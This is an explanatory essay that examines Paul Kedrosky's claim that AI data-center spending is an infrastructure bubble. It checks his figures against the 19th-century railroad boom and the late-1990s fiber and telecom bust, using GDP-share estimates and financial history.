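# Paul Kedrosky's comparison of AI spending with the railroad and telecom bubbles

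## What Kedrosky argues

Paul Kedrosky argues that spending on data centers for artificial intelligence is an infrastructure bubble, in which companies build so much that it can't earn enough to repay its financing, whether or not it is useful. He compares it with the American railroads of the 19th century and the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, and expects the people funding it to lose heavily. Kedrosky is a partner at the venture capital firm SK Ventures and a fellow at MIT's center for the digital economy. He told the journalist Derek Thompson in a September 2025 podcast interview, *This Is How the AI Bubble Could Burst*, that he also writes a newsletter for hedge funds.

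### Terms and precedents

Kedrosky's argument is about capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment rather than on running costs. Economists compare booms a century apart by dividing a year's capex by that year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produced. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, $600 billion of capex is 2 percent of GDP.

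The largest builders of data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Together these five spent roughly $97 billion on capital expenditure in 2020. Their spending rose to over $400 billion in 2025 and was on course to pass $800 billion in 2026, according to the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026).

An AI data center is a large building full of racks of computers, with heavy power and cooling equipment around them. Most of the computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first used for video games that also suit the matrix arithmetic behind AI models. Companies use them to train new models and answer users' requests. Kedrosky told Thompson that GPUs make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost for the biggest builders. Cooling and energy account for most of the rest, while the land, concrete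 and building frame are a fairly small share. Van Nieuwerburgh similarly puts the cost of a 200-megawatt campus at roughly $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment.

The American railroad boom peaked after the Civil War, when private companies raced to lay track across the continent. They raised much of the money by selling bonds, and Congress granted some of them public land. The historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, describes the 1870s as the last time private investment in a new kind of infrastructure reached 2 to 3 percent of GDP.

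The fiber boom was shorter. Between 1998 and 2000, telecom companies spent over $100 billion laying optical fiber (glass cable that carries data as pulses of light) across the United States. They expected internet traffic to grow explosively, according to *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), a blog post from the engineering society IEEE ComSoc.

### The argument in four premises

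Kedrosky gave a full account of his case in March 2026, in a second interview, which Thompson published as *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026). Together with his earlier remarks about chips, it comes to this:

1. AI capex is among the largest build-outs in American history relative to the economy. Kedrosky puts it in the top five.
2. Build-outs of that size have led to overbuilding and crashes, even when the technology was good.
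3. The builders' motives are the same as before. Each expects to be one of the few companies left standing.
4. AI equipment lasts a much shorter time than track or fiber, so a bust will leave less behind.

Kedrosky bases his forecast of a crash mostly on the historical record. He lists canals, railroads, rural electrification and fiber, and says that an AI boom without a crash would be the first exception in modern economic history. Four cases are not many, and anyone who compiles such a list from remembered bubbles will miss the booms that didn't end in a crash. The list omits the highway boom, which Van Nieuwerburgh counts among the major American build-outs. That omission is reasonable because taxpayers financed the interstates and no bondholders were waiting for a return. But federal loans paid for much of rural electrification, so it fits the list poorly by the same test. The claim is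 most plausible for privately financed build-outs, which include railroads and fiber, Kedrosky's two main examples.

Kedrosky treats the short life of chips as a difference from the railroads. "These are not railroads," he wrote in July 2025, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, "we aren't building century-long infrastructure." He therefore agrees with critics who object that a GPU is nothing like a steel rail. He sees the resemblance in how people finance and overbuild, and he thinks the short life of chips makes the aftermath worse.

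Kedrosky offers a reason why sensible companies would build too much. He told Thompson that railroad promoters put up with poor returns because each planned to buy up the others after the shakeout and then share the market with one or two rivals. According to Kedrosky, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, now says the same thing and expects one, two or perhaps three companies to remain.

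Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies can each spend 100 to compete for a place in an oligopoly, and that the two survivors will own businesses worth 200 each. If all five build, they spend 500 to win 400. A company that correctly puts its chances at two in five expects to get 80 back and stays out, while one that puts them at three in five expects 120 and builds. So at the outset, the hope of oligopoly produces a collective loss only if the builders overestimate their chances. But once a company has spent the first 100, it should spend another 50 if that keeps it in the race, even at the true odds, because the expected return of 80 is more than the additional 50.

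Kedrosky argues that hyperscalers keep spending because the first to announce a halt would signal to investors that it had given up its place in the future oligopoly, and they would punish its shares. He estimates that in about 2024, shareholders added two dollars to a company's market value for each dollar of AI capex it announced. By the autumn of 2025 they had become indifferent to such announcements, and soon afterwards they began to value companies less for making them. Spending rose anyway, which fits his theory but also fits a simpler one, that the companies expected enough demand to ignore their shareholders for a while.

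The hope of oligopoly may also prove well founded. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, a post from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, suggests that if AI raises productivity on a large scale, hyperscalers may be able to charge enough to justify what they have built, which earlier owners of infrastructure could not. On that view, Kedrosky is right about why hyperscalers are building but wrong about how it will turn out.

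### A claim about financing, not about whether AI works

Kedrosky argues that AI is an infrastructure bubble, not that AI doesn't work. He told Thompson that these are "two very different arguments," so showing that AI is useful does not refute his. He considers AI "an incredibly important technology." Railroads were also a very good idea, and people settled the western United States because of them.

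AI's usefulness still affects the outcome, because customers pay for what works and their payments have to cover the debt. Thompson left the 2025 interview convinced that AI spending was a bubble. By March 2026 he doubted it, mainly because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were bringing in revenue quickly.

Kedrosky has also been sceptical about the technology's progress, a separate argument that is easy to confuse with his argument about a bubble. In December 2025 he told the economist Paul Krugman, in *Talking With Paul Kedrosky* (2025), that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were "at a cul-de-sac" and improving more and more slowly outside software. The progress of models in 2026 has contradicted that claim. His bubble argument does not depend on it, since the railroads that failed did so even though their trains ran.

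### Four forces and a rational bubble

Kedrosky's second way of framing the boom deals more with its causes than its size. In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (2026), he wrote that most Western financial bubbles come from one or more of four forces: government, technology, real estate and credit. The AI boom has all four. The technology is the models and the chips. Real estate is involved because a data center is a building with a tenant, and because speculators now buy sites with rights to electricity, hoping to resell them. Credit comes from private lenders, often through separate companies that borrow against a single project. As for government, he told Krugman that some officials describe a contest with China that America must win at any cost.

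Kedrosky argues that AI spending is what he calls a rational bubble, in which everyone acts sensibly within their own field but their combined actions make no economic sense. He gives the example of a property developer who builds a data center and leases it to a hyperscaler. The developer knows little about AI and sees no need to, because in real estate what matters is whether the tenant will pay, and a company like Google or Meta will. The developer's lender reasons the same way and looks at who the tenant is rather than at the building. Neither has made a mistake, but they haven't asked whether the computers inside will earn back their cost.

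In finance, the older meaning of "rational bubble" is a price above the value of an asset's future income, which buyers knowingly pay because they expect to resell at a still higher price. This is reasonable only if the excess grows, on average, as fast as their money would elsewhere. Kedrosky's landlord is relying on a good tenant, not on resale. The trouble arises because everyone checks the tenant and nobody checks the project, which is more a failure of coordination than a bubble in the textbook sense.

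Kedrosky also uses the example to answer an objection from Thompson, who pointed out that railroad builders were often startups living on debt, while the hyperscalers are among the richest companies in history. Kedrosky replied that their wealth makes the problem worse, because people lend more freely to a borrower who cannot go broke. A tenant's good credit guarantees the rent only while the lease runs, which is four years in his example. If the building needs ten years of rent to pay for itself, the other six depend on renewal, when the landlord faces a very large company that may need less space and can afford to fight over the price.

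Kedrosky told Krugman that this was the first bubble to combine all four forces, and in March 2026 he repeated that there had never been such a moment. The railroads make that hard to accept. Steam railways were the new technology of their day, and the land grants brought together the other three forces: government, real estate and credit. In a broad strip along the route, the government gave the company alternate sections of land and kept the rest. Public land sold for $1.25 an acre, and if the railroad doubled the value of the government's half, the gift would cost the Treasury nothing. The company, now a huge landowner, could sell plots to settlers and issue securities with the land as collateral. In the March interview, Thompson summarized the historian Richard White's *Railroaded*, in which the builders of the transcontinental lines work closely with bad politicians, and Kedrosky agreed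 with every word.

By November 2026 he had softened the claim. The combination was now "historically rare, perhaps only comparable to the railroads." His sorting of other episodes had moved too:

| Episode | To Krugman, December 2025 | Kedrosky, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis of 2008 | real estate, credit | government, credit |
| Fiber boom | technology, some credit | technology, real estate |
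| AI data centers | all four, for the first time | all four, as perhaps only with the railroads |

Merging the two columns gives three forces each for the 2008 crisis and the fiber boom. The count depends a good deal on who sorts the forces and when, and it cannot measure how dangerous a boom is. The landlord's reasoning does not depend on it. The concession about the railroads helps the main comparison, because a boom with a close precedent is easier to learn from than one with none.

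In the same post, Kedrosky argues that the four forces make events move faster, like an electric car with a motor on each wheel. He also says they leave failure "over-specified," meaning that trouble can start in any of the four fields and most people will be watching the wrong one. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because a forecast that allows for a collapse starting in any of the four, with no date, will seem right for as long as people are nervous.

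### How the view developed

In July 2025, Kedrosky used the railroads mainly to show the scale of AI spending. In a passage that Willison quotes, he estimated that AI capex as a share of GDP was around 20 percent of the railroads' peak and rising quickly. In a September interview, also published as Thompson's *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop* (2025), he discussed the effects on the rest of the economy. He said the telecom boom of the 1990s had drawn capital away from American manufacturers and made it more expensive for them just as Chinese competition arrived. He argued that data centers were now doing the same, partly because large investment firms would rather make thirty enormous investments than thousands of small ones.

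The four forces were in place by November 2025, when Kedrosky appeared on the Bloomberg podcast episode *Why Paul Kedrosky Says AI Is Like Every Bubble*, hosted by Weisenthal and Alloway. He said there that the boom had "all the major ingredients of every historical bubble in a single bubble," a line highlighted in The Felder Report's *A Frankenstein of Financial Bubbles* (2025). At that point, the government's part in the boom was mostly talk of a rescue. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had just suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure and then withdrawn the idea. Weeks later, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* treats the two remarks as the start of a campaign for a bailout.

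In December Kedrosky told Krugman that AI spending was not yet at the level of the railroads but was "on a path to a similar place." By March 2026 he was using the railroads as his model for the whole episode, including its motives and crashes.

In his November 2026 post, Kedrosky wrote that events had largely matched his expectations, but that he had failed to see how intertwined the boom would become with government and how fragile that would make it. He added that this surprised him because government had always been one of the four forces in his model. Sacks's remark suggests that government involvement could instead sustain the boom for a time, since a government that fears a recession has a reason to keep construction going.

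## How large AI spending is as a share of GDP

Kedrosky's first premise, that AI capex is among the largest build-outs in American history, goes back to his July 2025 post "Honey, AI Capex is Eating the Economy." In a passage that Willison quotes, Kedrosky cited another analyst's estimate that AI capex might come to about 2 percent of US GDP that year, "given a standard multiplier." Others attributed the estimate to Kedrosky himself. Fortune (2025), for instance, reported that he put spending on AI data centers at nearly 2 percent of GDP.

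### The July 2025 calculation

Nvidia designs most of the GPUs in AI data centers and reports its sales every quarter, so analysts often start from those sales when they want a figure for the whole industry. According to Wccftech's *AI CapEx Might Equal ~2 Percent Of US GDP In 2025* (2025), the calculation went like this:

1. Nvidia's data center sales were running at $156 billion a year.
2. If Nvidia receives half of all AI capex in the United States, total capex is $156 billion ÷ 0.5 = $312 billion.
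3. A multiplier of 2 turns this into $624 billion.
4. Divided by a GDP of $30 trillion, that is 2.08 percent.

A multiplier accounts for the further spending that a first round of spending sets off. An electrician who wires a data center spends her wages in local shops, the shopkeepers spend what they earn from her, and so on. The $624 billion is therefore an estimate of the total that AI capex eventually adds to the economy, which is more than companies spent on data centers. Without the multiplier, capex is $312 billion, or 1.04 percent of GDP.

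The usual figures for railroads and telecom count only what companies spent on building. Railroad workers also spent their wages, so anyone who doubles the AI figure to include this kind of spending should also double the railroads' peak, from about 6 percent of GDP to 12. Comparing the doubled AI figure of 2 percent with the original 6 percent makes AI spending look a third as large as the railroad boom, when on equal terms it was about a sixth.

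The result also depends on the second step's assumption about the GPUs' share of costs. At 60 percent, the upper end of Kedrosky's later range, total capex falls to $260 billion. In addition, Nvidia sells chips worldwide, but the last step uses US GDP.

Companies' own accounts give almost the same total as the $312 billion above. Justin Fox, in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished, found that the five largest tech spenders had capex of $313 billion a year in the second quarter of 2025. The match is partly luck, because his figure includes foreign sites and spending unrelated to AI but leaves out smaller builders. Fox also cites Jens Nordvig of the research firm Exante Data, who used Nvidia's revenue to estimate that spending on AI data centers would be $387 billion in 2025. That was about 1.3 percent of GDP, up from 0.3 percent in 2023. AI capex in mid-2025 was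 therefore between 1 and 1.3 percent of GDP and growing fast.

### Where the railroads' 6 percent comes from

Kedrosky's claim that AI capex had reached about 20 percent of the railroads' peak is consistent with an estimate that applies no multiplier. According to Fox, he compared AI spending of 1.2 percent of GDP with railroad spending of 6 percent, and 1.2 is a fifth of 6. The same two figures appear in a July 2025 Exante Data analysis, which Robeco's *Intelligent infrastructure* summarizes. Wccftech misread the claim and reported that railroad spending had peaked at about 20 percent of GDP, more than three times Kedrosky's figure.

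The 6 percent figure seems to come from the economist Melville Ulmer, who published a history of investment in transport and utilities in 1960. Fox divided Ulmer's railroad figures by GDP estimates from the website MeasuringWorth. On that measure, railroad capex approached 6 percent of GDP in the early 1870s, averaged 2.4 percent over the 1870s and 1880s, and fell to 0.3 percent in the depression that followed the crisis of 1893. Tunguz (2025), in *Are We Being Railroaded by AI?*, also credits Ulmer and dates the peak to 1870, whereas Exante put it in the 1880s. Ulmer's annual figures begin in 1870, so they can't show whether spending was higher just before then.

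In *Long Cycles* (1954), Ulmer wrote that railroad investment "proceeded in towering waves." He studied how it followed the business cycle only for the years after 1909, because he considered the earlier annual figures less reliable.

GDP figures for the 1870s are also reconstructions, because the federal government published no national income accounts until the 1930s. Robert Gallman and other economic historians estimated the earlier totals, largely from a census taken once a decade, and had to decide how to treat the food and clothing that farm families made for themselves. If the economy of 1870 was a fifth larger than the estimate, the railroads' peak was 5 percent of GDP rather than 6.

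In the railroad boom before the Civil War, investment averaged 1.7 percent of GDP in the 1850s and peaked at 2.6 percent in 1854, according to *Railroad Infrastructure Investments and Economic Development in the Antebellum United States* (Pereira, Pereira and Hausman, 2017). The paper used data compiled by the economic historian Albert Fishlow. These are net figures, so they exclude the cost of replacing worn-out track and equipment, which capex normally includes. The difference can be large. In *Long-Term Trends* (1954), Ulmer put railroad investment in 1876–1886 at $520 million a year with replacements and $326 million without, in 1929 prices.

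By Ulmer's figures, railroad investment in constant dollars peaked around 1911, at more than twice its 1876–1886 level. The economy had grown faster, so railroad investment was a smaller share of it. The 6 percent figure reflects a small economy as well as a large boom, and it describes one or two exceptional years that historians can measure only roughly. The 2.4 percent average is more reliable because errors in individual years partly cancel out.

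### Smith's correction on telecom

Kedrosky's chart showed telecom investment peaking at 1 percent of GDP, below AI's 1.2 percent. In *Will data centers crash the economy?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2025) pointed out that the telecom figure was for 2020, when companies were building 5G mobile networks, and not for the dot-com years. For those years he used a 2004 article by the Federal Reserve economist Doms, *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, which gives telecom capex of $120 billion in 2000. That was about 1.2 percent of GDP, so AI spending in mid-2025 had matched telecom's share in 2000 but not passed it.

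Smith thought that "Kedrosky's point still stands," because data center spending was still climbing and there was no obvious reason to think it would peak in 2025. Later figures support him: in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, Slok (2026) puts hyperscaler capex at 1.4 percent of GDP for 2025, compared with 1.2 percent for telecom in 2000.

Telecom was only part of the 1990s boom. Companies in every industry were also buying computers and software, and Fox calculated that private investment in information technology reached 4.6 percent of GDP at the end of 2000. In the second quarter of 2025 it was 4.4 percent. Much of this investment is unrelated to AI, so the figure doesn't measure the size of the AI boom. But AI data centers are mostly computers, so comparing AI spending with telecom spending alone makes the 1990s boom look too small. Fox concluded in October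 2025 that AI was not yet quite the force that tech and telecom had been.

### What companies have spent

Hyperscaler capex has since roughly doubled. Van Nieuwerburgh expected the five companies' capex to exceed $800 billion in 2026. Spending of $800 billion would be about 2.5 percent of a $32 trillion economy, or twice telecom's share in 2000. He published the projection in September of that year, so it is unlikely to be far off.

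Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, assumes that about 70 percent of hyperscaler capex is spent in the United States. On that assumption, the five companies' domestic spending was about 1 percent of GDP in 2025 and will be about 1.75 percent in 2026.

Some of the hyperscalers' capex isn't for AI. Amazon, usually the largest spender, puts a considerable share of its capex into warehouses and delivery. According to Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by economists at the Federal Reserve, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. They add that hyperscalers increasingly lease data centers from other companies, so their capex also leaves out some AI spending, because it doesn't include the cost of those buildings.

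Epoch AI avoids both problems by starting from national statistics for spending inside the United States. It took the share of GDP that businesses spent on computers between 2015 and 2022, extended the trend to the present and attributed all spending above that trend to AI. It then added data center construction and an estimate for networking equipment. Using data updated in June 2026, Epoch AI found that the AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP.

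The trend line is the weak point because nobody knows what companies would have spent on computers without AI. The method understates the boom if companies have cut back on office machines to pay for AI, and overstates it if they are buying more of both. Soto and colleagues warn that such estimates may become less reliable over time as changes unrelated to AI accumulate in the data.

The 14 percent that Kedrosky mentioned to Krugman in December 2025 is sometimes cited alongside these much smaller figures, but it seems to refer to business investment, not GDP. Fourteen percent of GDP would have been $4.2 trillion, about ten times what the five hyperscalers spent that year.

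### What economists project

The claim that AI will be the largest build-out depends on projected spending. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American data center projects will require $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. That share would exceed those of the canal, railroad, electrification, highway and telecom booms. The estimate covers chips, buildings and power equipment, regardless of who pays for them.

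He starts from a list of projects. Developers would complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts afterwards, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. The first 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion, so roughly $2.8 trillion of the total must go to campuses that won't open until after 2032. Without that spending, the average drops to about 2.6 percent of GDP, only slightly above the railroads' share. In Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft, the average was 2.8 percent, based on a 200-gigawatt build-out costing $8.2 trillion.

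The table compares the booms by their peak year and by their average. The historical averages come from the March draft, and the highway peak comes from Tunguz.

| Build-out | Highest year, share of GDP | Average, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | about 6%, around 1870 | 2.4%, 1865–1890 |
| Interstate highways | 2.0%, 1964 | 1.6%, 1956–1973 |
| Electrification | not available | 1.1%, 1905–1925 |
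| Telecom and fiber | 1.2%, 2000 | 0.8%, 1996–2003 |
| AI, hyperscalers worldwide | about 2.5%, 2026 | not yet meaningful |
| AI, all US projects (projection) | not available | 3.63%, 2025–2032 |

Railroads rank far ahead of everything else when spending as a share of GDP is compared by highest year, but the AI projection has the highest average. Tunguz calculates that AI spending would have to reach $2.1 trillion a year by 2030 to match the railroads' peak. The two measures are easy to confuse. An article from Columbia Business School describes Van Nieuwerburgh's earlier figure of 2.8 percent as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak," but the figure is larger than the railroads' average, not their peak.

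The averages aren't quite comparable, because the periods differ in length. The railroads' 2.4 percent covers a quarter of a century and includes the long depression of the 1870s, when construction slumped. AI's 3.63 percent covers eight years in which spending is expected to stay high. If Kedrosky is right and a crash comes before 2032, the AI average will be lower than 3.63 percent.

The projection also depends on spending rising sharply. If hyperscaler capex approximates total AI spending so far, that spending was 1.4 percent of GDP in 2025 and 2.5 percent in 2026, and it would have to average about 4.2 percent over the remaining six years to meet the projection. In the consensus forecast that Slok cites, hyperscalers spend roughly 3 percent a year from 2027 to 2029, so other builders would have to add a good deal more. Even if spending falls short, AI could still rank high, because two-thirds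 of the projected investment would equal the railroads' average.

Money already spent supports Kedrosky's more modest claim that AI ranks among the top five infrastructure buildouts. As a share of GDP, hyperscaler capex in 2026 is above the telecom boom's peak year, even after subtracting the foreign 30 percent, and close to the peak year for the interstates. The claim holds only for infrastructure as he defines it, though. Home building reached 6.6 percent of GDP in 2005, by Slok's figures, and the mobilization for the Second World War was several times larger.

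Economists at the fund manager Vanguard compare the booms by how much investment rose as a share of GDP after each one began. AI investment had risen by about 1.1 percentage points in under four years. Railroad investment rose by about 1.3 points and telecom investment by about 1.2, each over about five years or more. By this measure, the three booms are similar in size, and AI's has been the fastest.

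### AI's share of economic growth

Kedrosky has also claimed that AI supplied half or more of American GDP growth. Spending that makes up 1 percent of the economy can account for that much growth, because growth depends on how much spending changes from year to year. If AI capital spending rises by half a percent of GDP in a year when the economy grows by 1 percent, that increase accounts for half the growth.

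That is close to what happened in early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Tombs and Oliver Allen of the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 1.1 percent in the first half of the year and would have grown by 0.6 percent without AI spending. AI spending therefore accounted for a little under half of growth. For the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, the same economists attributed nearly a fifth of 2.2 percent growth to AI capital spending, according to Fortune (2026). AI's contribution had hardly changed, going from 0.5 percentage points to a little over 0.4, but its share of growth fell by more than half because the rest of the economy grew faster.

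AI's share of growth varies even more from quarter to quarter. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all of the growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, while Pantheon put its share for the whole year at a fifth. "Half or more" is therefore true of some weak periods but not of 2025 as a whole.

Imports reduce the contribution further. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending and subtracting imports. When a company buys a $4 million rack of computers from Taiwan, investment and imports each rise by $4 million, and American GDP doesn't change. People who estimate AI's share of growth often count the investment without subtracting the imports.

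Soto and colleagues estimated how much spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers contributed to GDP growth after subtracting net imports of computers and parts. For each type of spending, they multiplied its share of GDP in the previous quarter by its annualized growth rate, with a small adjustment. In a hypothetical example, if computer purchases are 1 percent of GDP and grow at 40 percent a year, they contribute 0.4 percentage points. If three-quarters of the additional computers are imported, subtracting 0.3 points for imports leaves 0.1. Trade statistics don't separate servers for businesses from laptops for households, so the economists counted only a fraction of these imports, equal to the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods.

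The economists found that AI-related spending still contributed meaningfully to growth between the start of 2025 and early 2026, mostly through software and computers. The net effect varied considerably, and imports offset much of the investment in quarters when they surged. The estimate is rough. It includes a lot of software and power equipment that isn't for AI, which makes the contribution look larger, but it leaves out communications equipment, some of which goes into data centers, which makes the contribution look smaller.

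Fox's figures suggest a similar correction for the earlier part of the boom. Between 2023 and 2025, AI capex rose by about 1 percent of GDP on Nordvig's estimate, and net imports of information technology rose by almost half a percent of GDP. If AI caused most of that increase in imports, the boost to American production was only a little over half the rise in capex. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, looked at the capex of early 2025 and judged that "the hype has gotten ahead of impact."

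Even a figure net of imports doesn't show how the economy would have done without AI. Pantheon's 0.6 percent equals the growth AI added only if nothing else would have taken its place, but some of the money, electricians and electricity would have gone to other projects. Kedrosky has reason to agree, since he argues that data centers are drawing capital away from manufacturers, and any growth lost there has to be subtracted from AI's contribution.

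Imports matter much less to Kedrosky's argument about a bubble. A company that pays $4 million for a rack has to earn the money back wherever the rack was made, and its lenders lose just as much if it can't. Total capex, including the chips from Taiwan, is therefore the relevant figure for both. Correcting for imports mainly changes the forecast for the rest of the economy. If companies stop building, foreign suppliers will lose a large part of the orders, so American production will fall by less than capex.

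## What followed the railroad and telecom busts

Kedrosky's second premise is that build-outs of this size lead to overbuilding and crashes, and the railroads are his main evidence. He told Thompson in March 2026 that companies eventually abandoned roughly half of the track they had laid in the peak periods of the mid-19th century. Crashes in 1873, 1878 and 1887 each put many companies and financial institutions out of business. Railroads still made up about 62 percent of the value of the American stock market in 1900. He gave no sources for these figures.

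### How the 1873 crash worked

Stock markets were small in the 1870s, so railroads raised more than three-quarters of their construction money by selling bonds, according to Ahamed. A bond commits a company to fixed interest payments whatever it earns. Suppose a railroad costs $10 million to build and borrows $7.5 million of that at 7 percent. If it makes $700,000 a year before interest and owes $525,000 in interest, it has $175,000 left for shareholders. If its profit before interest falls by 30 percent, to $490,000, it can't pay the interest and goes bankrupt. A railroad that had sold only shares would pay a smaller dividend instead.

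The American railroad network doubled to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, but some lines duplicated others, and some ran through thinly settled country with little traffic. By autumn 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies were paying dividends. New money was also becoming scarce. European investors had long financed American railroads, but the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 threw their markets into turmoil. The Rothschilds, who ran the world's largest bank, would now underwrite American railroad bonds only if the US government guaranteed them.

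Jay Cooke, the most prominent banker in the country, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. By the beginning of 1873 he had raised $14 million, and the railroad had laid less than a third of its track. To keep construction going, he lent the railroad money from his own bank. His depositors could withdraw their money at any time, while the railroad could not repay him for years, if ever. On September 18, 1873, New York's largest banks stopped lending to him, and his bank closed.

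The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Investors dumped railroad bonds, so railroads that needed new loans to finish a line or repay old debts couldn't get them. Within two years a third of all railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* that more than 100 railroads went bankrupt, also close to a third of the companies. Railroads laid over 7,000 miles of track in 1871 but fewer than 2,000 in 1875, and iron mills and construction crews lost the work.

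According to the economics publication EconoFact, investors stopped buying bonds, railroads then went bankrupt, and the bankruptcies brought down Cooke's bank, but in Ahamed's account most of the defaults came after Cooke failed. Both accounts begin with a shortage of buyers for new bonds. Track-laying had already slowed in 1872, so Cooke's failure probably turned an existing decline into a panic.

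### Checking Kedrosky's railroad claims

Kedrosky is right that the railroads went through repeated crashes, but two of his dates, 1878 and 1887, are wrong. Economic historians usually list the panics of the period as 1873, 1884 and 1893. The year 1878 fell near the end of the depression that followed the 1873 panic, and 1887 was the record year for laying track. Ahamed counts three booms and busts in railroad construction between 1869 and 1896. After the 1893 panic, companies with about a quarter of the country's railroad mileage were in receivership, run by court-appointed managers on behalf of their creditors.

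The abandonment claim is weaker. The network kept growing for more than forty years after Cooke's failure and peaked at about 254,000 miles in 1916. It is now about 140,000 miles, or 45 percent smaller. Kedrosky's "roughly half" therefore resembles the decline of the whole network since 1916, which includes track from every period. Most of that decline came after cars and trucks had taken much of the railroads' business, so it is poor evidence of overbuilding in the 1870s.

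Some of the later abandonment reflects early overbuilding, though. Rival promoters had laid parallel lines a few miles apart, and when railroads merged in the 20th century they closed the duplicates. From 1920 a railroad also needed federal permission to abandon a line, so some unprofitable track stayed open for decades. Mileage figures don't distinguish these closures from those caused by competition from trucks. The missing dividends of 1872 and the defaults that followed are better evidence, and they support Kedrosky's conclusion.

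The 62 percent is about right; the financial historians Dimson, Marsh and Staunton give 63 percent for the start of 1900. In the fuller transcript of the interview with Thompson, Kedrosky takes the figure as a sign that the market had "rewarded" the build-out. But an industry can have a large market value because investors have put a great deal of money into it. Many of the railroads on the exchange in 1900 had recently been bankrupt. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan had reorganized them by giving bondholders new bonds with lower interest and making shareholders pay to keep their stakes. Investors who bought in after the reorganizations did much better than those who had paid to build the track.

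### The telecom bust

Internet traffic was doubling about once a year in the late 1990s, according to Fortune (2025), but telecom executives often claimed that it was doubling every 100 days. At the claimed rate, traffic would grow more than twelvefold in one year and nearly 2,000-fold in three, compared with eightfold in three years if it doubled annually.

The builders also underestimated supply. Engineers learned to send many colors of light through one strand of glass at once, each carrying its own data. Companies could all then raise the capacity of their existing cables by changing the equipment at each end, and prices for long-distance capacity collapsed.

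Equipment makers made the boom look stronger by lending to their customers. If a manufacturer lends a new phone company $100 million to buy its switches, it reports $100 million in sales although no money has come in from outside. If the customer fails, the manufacturer loses both the loan and future orders. Lucent, the largest American maker of telecom equipment, lent heavily this way. Its revenue fell 69 percent, from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002, by Tunguz's figures, though part of that fall came from businesses Lucent had spun off. Spin-offs don't explain the declines at other suppliers. Fortune reports that revenue at Ciena, which made optical equipment, fell from $1.6 billion to $300 million, and that shares in Corning, the largest producer of fiber, fell from nearly $100 to about $1.

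Share prices peaked early in 2000, but American business investment kept rising for another three quarters, according to Econbrowser's *Imagine* (2026). By 2003, telecom companies' capital spending had fallen to roughly half its 2000 level.

The best-known failure among the fiber builders was Global Crossing, which began in 1997 and built a network across 27 countries, according to Sharp's *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past* (2026). In 2001 it raised another $1 billion and declared the network "fully funded," but it filed for bankruptcy 221 days later. Shareholders got nothing, although the founder, Gary Winnick, had already sold $700 million of stock. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Its managers had hidden billions of dollars in running costs by recording them as capital spending, so some of the investment reported during the boom never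 took place.

Four years after the crash, 85 to 95 percent of the fiber laid in the 1990s was still unused, Fortune reports. That figure doesn't measure how much money was wasted, because digging a trench costs much more than the glass, and a company that is already digging has good reason to lay spare strands. The bankruptcies are a better measure of the overbuilding, because they show that the strands in use did not earn enough to pay for the whole network.

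New owners bought the networks cheaply. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5 percent of the reorganized Global Crossing, which valued all its shares at about $400 million. The company had listed $22 billion in assets when it went bankrupt. Level 3, a competitor, bought Global Crossing in 2011, and much of the network is still in use. Verizon bought what remained of WorldCom. Google and other internet companies bought or leased unused fiber to connect their data centers, and online video eventually supplied much of the traffic that the builders had expected years earlier.

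IEEE ComSoc lists Qwest among the large companies that collapsed, though it avoided bankruptcy and another phone company later bought it. Krugman told Kedrosky that everything Qwest's 1990s advertisements promised about fiber came true, though not for Qwest.

### Why the telecom bust did less damage

The two busts had very different effects on the rest of the economy:

| | After the 1873 panic | After the telecom boom |
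|---|---|---|
| Length of the recession | 65 months | 8 months, in 2001 |
| Large bank failures | Jay Cooke & Co. and others | none |
| Central bank | none | Federal Reserve, which cut its interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent in 2001 |
| Prices | wholesale prices down about 30 percent by 1879 | consumer prices still rising |

The first row exaggerates the difference. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, counts the whole period from October 1873 to March 1879 as a recession, but later reconstructions of industrial output suggest that it fell for only about two years. Even so, the 1870s were much worse than 2001, when the economy still grew by about 1 percent.

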